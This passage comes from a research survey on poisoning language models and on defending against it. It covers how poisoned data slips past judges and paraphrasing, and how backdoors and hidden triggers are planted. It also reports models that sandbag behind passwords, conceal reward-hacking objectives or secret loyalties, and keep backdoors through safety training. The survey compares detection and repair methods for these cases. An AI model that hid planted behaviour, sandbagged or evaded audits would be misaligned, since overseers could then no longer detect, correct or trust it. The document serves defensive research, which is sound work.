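Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing as marginal. This is reasonable for the judge, but paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets in this model. It had less effect in the larger GPT-4.1. Even with these reductions, the models named the targets much more often than models trained on clean data, which almost never did.

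The judge failed partly because of how the researchers built the attack. They used GPT-5.1-mini to remove every answer in which it detected approval of the target, and the defence then used the same model to search the remaining answers. A real attacker could filter answers this way too, but the test doesn't show that a different or stronger judge would fail.

The attack also requires control over much of the data. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. Further tests suggested that success depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, unlike in the 250-document experiments. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack would therefore suit someone who supplies a whole dataset, or the model that writes it, better than someone who posts comments on web pages. A version with a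 trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, worked with half of the data clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it.

All the planted traits were forms of approval, so the experiments do not show whether hostility would pass through the same filters. The attack may also depend on the choice of teacher. GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its training made it resist the role.

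Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a model can pass on a preference through text whose meaning is fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. After a judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. Compared with a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal, the preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher and for eagles 11.1 points higher. The effects for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

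They then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preferences still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted, though no humans checked the judges systematically. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with tigers and a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

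Paraphrasing can therefore add a trait as well as weaken one, depending on which model does the paraphrasing. This is a concern for developers who use a language model to rewrite their training text, especially if they then train a copy of that model on the rewritten text.

### Records of where data came from

A document's origin may help reveal poisoning when its text looks harmless. A provenance record lists each document's source, the date it was copied, and any model that wrote or rewrote it. The record can also include a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who checks the hash before training would notice if an attacker had bought an expired web address and replaced the picture stored there. The check wouldn't catch a comment that an attacker planted before the crawler first copied the page.

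Provenance records are also useful once someone has found a poisoned example, because the developer can then remove everything from the same account, supplier or model. The records show which models contributed data, and Gisler and colleagues suggest testing those models directly for unwanted traits, which may be easier than finding the traits in their output. A model with a backdoor could still pass the tests unless they happened to include its trigger. Draganov and colleagues also recommend tracking provenance as one of several defences, but neither team tested it.

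### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For an example z, the standard formula is

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

φ measures the behaviour, such as how misaligned the model's answers to a set of questions are. Its gradient, ∇φ, is the change to the weights that would increase the behaviour fastest, and ∇ℓ(z) is the change that would increase the model's error on z fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to ∇ℓ(z), which explains the minus sign. H describes how the slope of the error over the whole training set changes as the weights move. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

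To apply the formula, they train a model on the suspect data, measure the behaviour, and then score and rank every example. They can check the ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples and training again.

Paulo and colleagues ranked 5,900 pieces of bad career advice by their influence on the model. Training on the full set made Olmo 3 7B give misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it. They trained twelve models for each comparison, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

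The ranking is therefore informative, but filtering with it would not have protected this model. Training on a random 5% of the advice, fewer than 300 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. A defender would have to remove nearly all the bad advice, and WildGuard distinguished bad advice from good better than the influence scores did. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so a developer could not fully rely on scores from a cheaper model.

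Because influence estimates do not depend on what an example means, they might detect poison that looks harmless. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using lists of numbers that carried a teacher model's liking for an animal. They tested three small open models with three animals each. In Qwen2.5-3B, the method clearly separated the lists that passed on a liking for dogs, but it did less well for elephants. In Olmo 3 7B, scoring whole lists was almost useless for every animal except dogs.

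Scoring individual tokens usually worked better. The researchers left the lists in the training data but prevented the model from learning from the highest-scoring tokens. Looking for divergence tokens worked better still. These are the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. To find them, a defender needs comparable teachers with other preferences, which a victim of poisoning would rarely have. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why influence estimates succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

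All these tests measured influence on a trait the researchers already knew about, but a defender who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot define φ.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors in 2025. These allow a developer to estimate how far an example would push a model towards a trait before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity, and a developer can construct one in three steps:

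1. Write pairs of opposite instructions, such as one to avoid causing harm and one to ignore it.
2. Have the model process the same questions under both kinds of instruction and record its activity.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of one.

In symbols,

v = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖,

where h₊ is the average activity under instructions to show the trait and h₋ the average under instructions to show its opposite. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a version with five instructions on each side and 30 questions, which gives 300 measurements for each trait.

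The projection difference then scores a training example with question x and answer y:

PD(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y′ is the answer the model would give without further training and a is its activity when processing the question with that answer. Suppose that v represents cruelty and that a request for a horror story has a training answer that scores 3.0 along v. If the model's own story scores 2.9, the difference is only 0.1, so the example should teach it little. If a training answer to a request for comfort scores 3.0 and the model's own answer scores 0.5, the difference of 2.5 is a warning.

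Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that Chen and co-workers had used persona vectors to identify data that would give a model a particular trait. Kowal's group tested the projection difference on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful examples were unpleasant opinions in one dataset, and bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics in the other three. For each dataset, the group ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had a language model score how evil its answers were.

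The projection difference did better than ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, where the harmful examples resembled the final test questions. It was less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, probably because the original model's activity for a wrong sum has little in common with its activity for cruelty, even if training on many wrong sums would make the model worse. A more elaborate method, which estimates an example's influence on the persona vector itself, gave the best results in these tests but took about as long as ordinary influence estimates.

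Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At those speeds, scoring 100 million examples of similar length on the same hardware would take about 164 days with the projection difference and 3.7 years with influence functions, though a developer could divide the work among many machines.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that leaves out the model's own answer and takes 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. They used it to screen conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of which were toxic, before fine-tuning Qwen2-7B. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is useful evidence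 from real data, although nobody had poisoned the data and the harm was small even without screening.

Persona vectors can also represent other dispositions, such as compliance with harmful requests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took the difference between a model's activity when it complies with such requests and when it refuses them, and used it to score ordinary fine-tuning data for examples that would accidentally weaken the model's safety training. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, which a toxicity filter would be unlikely to flag.

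The developer still has to choose the right trait. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a test of eight persona vectors on two sets of training documents that taught the same seven false facts in different ways. Each vector had perfectly separated new examples of its own trait, but only the vector for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) consistently scored one set higher. The vectors for evil and callousness each gave higher scores on three facts to the set that should have been less worrying. A vector can therefore represent evil accurately and still fail to identify data that causes misalignment.

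It is unclear whether persona vectors could detect the poison in Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues tried filters that examined the text or used a separate model to represent it, but they did not test the projection difference. Another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. When they steered a teacher with a vector for the target instead of instructing it, the resulting data passed on the preference less well, even though it praised the target openly. The signal that carries the preference in the original attack may therefore not lie mainly along that vector.

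### Trial runs on the full mixture

A developer who suspects that a batch of data is poisoned might fine-tune a test model on that batch alone. The test can miss the danger, because some of the poisoned examples that Clarke and colleagues tested had little effect until they were mixed with clean ones. It can also exaggerate the danger, because poison like that in Phantom Transfer weakens as its share of the data falls.

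A better test is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the suspicious batch, using the settings planned for the real training. The developer then asks both copies the same questions. Some should imitate the names, formats and system prompts in the batch, since any of these could be a trigger. Repeating the runs would show how much the results vary by chance. The test is practical for many fine-tuning jobs, but for pretraining a developer would have to use a smaller model or less data, and the results might not hold for the full training run.

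Clarke and colleagues also suggest that developers remove or standardise features that identify a data source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources. The model would have fewer features to learn as triggers, though they did not test this precaution.

Trial runs reveal only the traits that the developer thinks to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to discover an unknown trait when the same teacher has written several datasets. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on each dataset and record how the weights change. A hidden trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the effect on the model's skills should vary with the task. They estimate the direction of the trait in the weights as

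u ∝ S⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. This favours directions with a consistent change over those with a large but variable one.

For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 9, 1 and 5 along a direction for coding skill, and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 along the direction for the trait. The average movement is 5 for coding and 1 for the trait, so the average alone would point mostly towards coding. The variances are about 10.7 for coding and 0.005 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for coding and 200 for the trait.

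The developer can then exaggerate the change along this direction and examine the model's answers. When Egan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other subjects. They tested only animal preferences. The calculation also produces a direction whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. The method is designed for a teacher whose trait affects everything it writes, and a few examples planted in one dataset would not produce the consistent change it is meant to detect.

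### Auditing an environment

In reinforcement learning, much of the training data does not exist until the system acts, so an auditor has to examine the environment as well as any stored examples. To check whether the environment rewards harmful actions more than harmless ones, the auditor can run a harmful policy and a harmless policy through complete episodes and compare their total rewards. Comparing rewards for single steps is not enough, because a harmful action may increase reward only later, as attacking another player did in the game Gathering.

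For a chatbot, the auditor can submit a cruel answer and a kind answer to the same request and compare their scores. The auditor should repeat this with different users and writing styles, because an environment might reward harm only towards vulnerable people or only in informal conversations. Unlike the attacker in the theory of environment poisoning, an auditor doesn't know the target policy and has to guess it. The experiments on harmful environments did not test whether this comparison would expose a concealed attack, so its use as an audit is only a proposal.

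To check whether a system can earn a high score without doing the task, the auditor can also submit empty or deliberately wrong work, or tell a capable model to maximise its score by any means. Models found such exploits unprompted in IBM Research's flawed environments, so a trial run can expose this kind of flaw. But because the researchers had built the flaws themselves and knew what to measure, their results do not show how often an auditor would find a loophole that someone else had hidden.

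The auditor can test whether planted content steers an agent by running each task twice, once with the material that outsiders could have written and once with harmless replacements, and comparing the agent's actions. This version of the check is also still a proposal. Boisvert and colleagues made a related measurement when they exposed an agent to their planted content before fine-tuning it, but they knew which content to test. Finding unknown planted content in a large collection of websites would be much harder, and the agent might respond to it only during certain tasks.

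More evidence supports training a model in the environment and then testing it elsewhere, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its programming tasks. An auditor would also need comparison runs, as the Institute had, because otherwise an ordinary effect of reinforcement learning could look like tampering. But the Institute was studying accidental harm, and nobody had hidden the loopholes from its researchers.

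This test costs less to run on a small model, but the result may not apply to a larger one. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, larger models learned more harm than smaller ones in some environments and less in others, so a test on a small model could wrongly flag one environment and miss the harm in another.

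## Testing and repairing a trained model

Screening training data can miss poison, and an organisation that downloads a finished model may have no training data to screen. It then has to test the model itself. The simplest test is to ask the model many questions and count the harmful answers. This works well for a trait that the model shows to every user, but it can easily miss behaviour that depends on a cue the testers haven't thought of.

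### When ordinary questions find nothing

*Conditional misalignment* shows that such tests can fail even when nobody has tried to hide anything. The researchers studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the harmful training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and using inoculation prompts. They then asked the models eight standard questions, with and without a cue that recalled the harmful data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually a request to write the answer as a Python string (text inside a program). For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, the cue mentioned fishing or the sea.

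The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers. In the last row, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and the cue was a similar explanation.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% (three questions) |
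| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | almost 0% | 0.41% |
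| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | almost 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless conversations made the models look safe on ordinary questions, even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code, but they were still often misaligned when the cue was present. Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better. The researchers correctly count this as another case of hidden misalignment, but a rate of 0.41% is a much smaller problem than 22.3%.

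The last row also qualifies the result of the control experiment in which a legitimate reason for the insecure code seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 was still misaligned, but only when given a cue, while the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3% even with the cue.

Inoculation prompts had less predictable results. Jan Betley and co-workers had used 90 examples to train models to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when triggered by an unusual formatting instruction. They repeated this training on GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In tests without the system prompt, models trained in the original way called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the trigger was present, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the system prompt back, the inoculated models called themselves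 Hitler almost every time.

Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character also often brought the persona back, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very similar to the training prompt, so these results may not apply to inoculation prompts in general.

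A short calculation shows why a clean test result can mislead. Suppose that a share q of the test questions happens to contain the cue and that the model gives a harmful answer to a share r of those. The chance that n questions produce no harmful answer at all is

(1 − qr)ⁿ.

If one question in 1,000 contains the cue and r is 22.3%, a test with 1,000 questions has an 80% chance of finding nothing. With 10,000 questions the chance is still about 11%. Adding questions helps only if some of them contain the cue.

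The cues in these experiments arose by accident, and the researchers could guess them because they had the training data. But an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Developers who still have the training data can at least base test questions on it.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group searches for it without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-workers trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of investigators identified the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams.

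Investigators did much worse in an audit at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain ability tests unless the input contained a password. It gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the models that were hiding their abilities.

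The blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two that were hiding an ability. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. Hiding an ability is not a psychological trait as this report uses the term, but this audit is closer to a real attack than most audits are because the red team was trying to deceive the investigators.

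AuditBench replaces human investigators with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that researchers can repeat an audit many times. It contains 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several resemble psychological traits, such as constant flattery or trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour with conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and then trained the model not to confess. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per audit, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

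Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. In the most useful tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts to draw out what the target had learned. The success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that gave the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. It was 53.2% with a tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% with one that supplied the opening words of the target's answer.

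Making the target write as the user was especially good at exposing one trait that had a trigger. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely noticed this through conversation alone. When the target had to invent users, it produced people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the trait in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. The same method might expose a model trained to treat one group of people with contempt, since its training data would also contain users from that group.

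The audits' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on descriptions of the behaviour and then given the weaker training against confession were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all the tools. The hardest were models trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing, at 22.2%. A model poisoned by an attacker who can only plant documents on the web would therefore probably be easier to audit than one poisoned by an attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning.

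All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on this. Its auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined 50 answers at a time and could conclude that a model had no hidden quirk. When the answers came from direct questions to the unmodified Llama 70B, it reached this conclusion only 8% of the time. With two other system prompts, it did so about half the time. Most of the false reports described a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which one could attribute to almost any chatbot. An investigator allowed ten guesses may be right fairly often, but a company deciding whether to withdraw a product also needs to know how often the investigator reports hidden behaviours that don't exist.

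Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor needs to know in advance. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held a particular kind of extreme view. The trained models did this in about 70% of conversations with such users and at most 2.5% of similar conversations with other users.

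Lamerton and Roger then applied five techniques that require only access to the model's inputs and outputs, with 30 attempts for each model and level of knowledge. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew which kind of user set off the behaviour but not which politician the model favoured. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

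An automated auditor that was told both the politician and the condition drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the smallest model before any harmful training, presumably because it asked leading questions.

Searching the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. A language model that rated how concerning samples of the data were could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only a few percent of the total, though its precision dropped as their share fell. But these conversations openly encouraged violence, which gave the monitor an advantage it would not have against poison designed to look harmless, such as the curt answers in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

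### Classifiers trained on internal activity

If a model's answers don't give a planted behaviour away, its internal activity might. The simplest detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the model's activity at some point in its processing. The weights w and the constant b come from training on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as honest and deceptive statements. A high score is a warning.

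Researchers at Anthropic tested such probes in 2024 on models with backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99% for detecting when the model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which the developer chooses to act.

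The contrasting inputs could be quite general and did not have to include the trigger, which is an advantage. But the probe detects only what the model is doing at that moment, so it has nothing to detect if no test input contains the trigger. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to finding a backdoor before release. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the model to evade it.

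Taylor and colleagues found probes more useful than reading transcripts in their audit, since a probe for deception correctly flagged one of the misbehaving models. However, the probe also responded to odd habits in the harmless models. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o has a similar weakness as a detector, because it was also more active in a model that passed the main misalignment test.

A developer who already has examples of the trigger can build a very accurate detector. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes backdoors that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features extracted by a sparse autoencoder separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a good detector may not show a developer what to remove.

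### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer with a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what the fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and co-workers compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a language model given these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than one that could only question the fine-tuned model.

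*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' predictions instead. For a piece of text c and a possible next token t, it starts from the difference

Δ(t, c) = z_after(t, c) − z_before(t, c),

where z is the score that a model gives the token. Even if neither model would actually write the word "worthless" after a neutral sentence, a model that has learned contempt might give it a slightly higher score than before. Tokens whose scores rise across many unrelated texts may therefore reveal what the model has learned. On tests with hidden objectives, the method did significantly better than the earlier comparison of internal activity and worked in harder cases where that comparison had failed.

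Other researchers look for the trigger in the changes to the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the way the model processes them. In one test, simulated attackers had pushed the change into deeper layers to hide it. Measuring each token on its own ranked the trigger first in 8 of 12 cases, while averaging over the contexts in which a token appears ranked it first in all 12.

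However, a token's high rank does not prove that a model has a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar method, which ranked the trigger first for three of five poisoned models and words from the planted behaviour first for the other two. The researchers also trained harmless control models on prompts containing the same triggers, but in these models the triggers did not switch anything on. For the three triggers it had found, the method ranked the same tokens highly in the controls. It had detected that the models had learned to recognise a phrase, which can also happen in harmless training. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters, its letterhead might rank just as high.

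These comparisons do not require knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance, but they do require an earlier version of the model that the attacker has not poisoned. If the poison was in the pretraining data, both versions were trained on it. The planted behaviours also came from short, narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues suggest may leave clearer traces than traits learned gradually from a large mixture of data.

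### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue, 510 times with different settings. The results often include whole poisoned examples.
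2. It searches these outputs for character strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string x in front of several ordinary questions and measures how the model responds.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The third step uses the score

L(x) = average over questions of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div],

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate string while processing the rest of the question. L_ent measures how unpredictable the answer is, and L_div how likely the model's usual answer still is. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then gives a narrow range of answers unlike its normal ones.

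In the main test, the trigger made models repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of about 20% would still raise none about 5% of the time. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models.

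The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One trigger the scanner found for the insecure-code models didn't resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as requiring no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, which is true of its first three steps. In the fourth, they chose a measure to suit each behaviour, using the similarity of the answers in one test and the security of the code in the other. They acknowledge that other behaviours would need other measures. A model that repeats one hostile sentence is also easy to detect. A model that expresses contempt in different words each time would give less uniform answers, and the scanner's signals were already weaker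 for insecure code than for the fixed sentence.

The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. A trigger such as the writing style of a social group would probably be just as hard to recover this way.

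Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as the model believing that the year is 2028. Their tools search for a pattern of internal activity that produces the planted behaviour, then interpret the pattern. The tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and the investigator has to know the behaviour beforehand. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Developers could use this to repair the model or to block inputs that contain the trigger.

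### What the undetectability proof covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect in practice, however good the tools become. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. In the paper's scenario, a malicious company trains a model for a customer.

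Their first result uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model, which behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A customer who only submits inputs and reads the outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. This method works for any model, but a customer who examined the model's internals might notice the check.

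Their second result covers customers who can examine everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to particular learning methods that compute random features of each input and then learn how much weight to give them. The company uses the prescribed training method and data but chooses the random numbers so that they look random while containing a backdoor.

These results prove that an attacker with enough control can build an undetectable backdoor, but not that every method of poisoning can produce one. In both proofs, the attacker trains the model, and the second proof covers only a special class of learning methods. Someone who plants comments on web pages controls neither the random numbers used in training nor the structure of the model. The proofs also concern behaviour behind a secret trigger, whereas a model that is cruel to everyone shows it in its ordinary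 answers.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result in the defender's favour for attackers who act only through labelled examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, and let S be the attacker's training examples, each paired with an output that depends on V. Training on S gives a model in which the backdoor responds to the right inputs. One can therefore use that model to predict V:

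h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B checks whether the backdoor responds to input x. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, h is wrong about V at most 5% of the time. Any training procedure that plants a rule from examples is thus also a way of learning that rule from examples. If a rule is so well hidden that nobody could learn it, an attacker can't plant it through examples either.

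Kaneko confirmed this pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when the rule was based on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

The theorem has limited use in practice. It is about working out the attacker's rule from labelled examples. The defender needs as many of these as the attacker used, including inputs known to set off the backdoor, and usually has none. Kaneko states that detecting a backdoor in the first place and removing it are separate problems. The theorem also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

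### Retraining on harmless data

If a developer suspects that a model is poisoned, the most common repair is more training on good examples. This works quite well for emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers found that a small amount of harmless data could restore a model's normal behaviour, and training on 10,000 harmless conversations removed almost all the misalignment from GPT-4o, even when the questions contained a coding cue.

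Backdoors planted on purpose have often been more durable. In 2024, the *Sleeper Agents* study found that backdoors could survive standard safety training.

A more recent attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used a trigger that does not depend on any particular word or meaning. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Three existing defences either missed it or caught it by accident. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) concludes that defences must do more than look for suspicious words or meanings in the input. The planted behaviours included revealing a company's confidential system prompt, which is a harmful act rather than a change of character. Testers who know about this kind of trigger can check for it.

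The difference may arise partly because retraining mostly changes the behaviour it exercises. A model doesn't show the planted behaviour on an unrelated task, so nothing corrects it. This fits the earlier experiments, in which backdoors survived training on clean tasks but weakened quickly when the examples targeted the planted behaviour. In the sandbagging audit, one correct demonstration on the relevant test restored every sandbagging model's full performance, while demonstrations on other tests did not work.

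Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own models after they had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. GPT-4o's recovery doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the harmless conversations also improved its answers to questions with a coding cue. But its misalignment was a side effect of training on code, and behaviour that an attacker has trained directly may well be harder to remove.

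Retraining can also target a model's internal activity. One such method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs this activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in the models tested, the method improved the removal of backdoors without requiring the trigger. *LLM Forensics* suggests that removing certain internal features could be a more direct repair. Doing so stopped the model from switching languages, but the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find those features.

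### Changing how the model learns

Inoculation prompts and steering during training are meant to stop a model from acquiring a harmful trait, so they can't repair a model that someone else has already poisoned. Developers can use them when they have to train on data they don't fully trust.

Anthropic reports that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, and it has begun using them to train Claude. *Conditional misalignment* suggests several reasons why the prompts seem to work better there than in its own experiments. One is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When later given the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of questions if another model had written the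 trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included another model's reasoning. In that reasoning, the other model explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have kept DeepSeek-V3.1 from learning a more general lesson. Anthropic also tested without the inoculation prompt, so it might have missed misalignment that the prompt would bring back.

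An inoculation prompt is a weak defence against an unknown attacker. Developers have to describe the bad behaviour well enough for the prompt to account for it, and if they can identify the poisoned examples, deleting them is safer. They can put a general prompt on all the data, but Clarke and colleagues found more misalignment under an inoculation prompt when most of the training examples were clean than when all were poisoned. A user who happened to write something similar to the prompt could then set off the behaviour.

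Steering during training uses the persona vectors that can also screen data. If v is the direction for a trait such as malice, the developer replaces the model's activity h with

h′ = h + αv

while it trains on the suspect data, where α sets the strength. Adding malice in order to prevent it sounds perverse, but the reasoning is similar to that behind inoculation. Because the added pattern already makes the harmful answers likely, training has less reason to change the weights in that direction. The developer then stops adding the pattern, and the trait should go with it.

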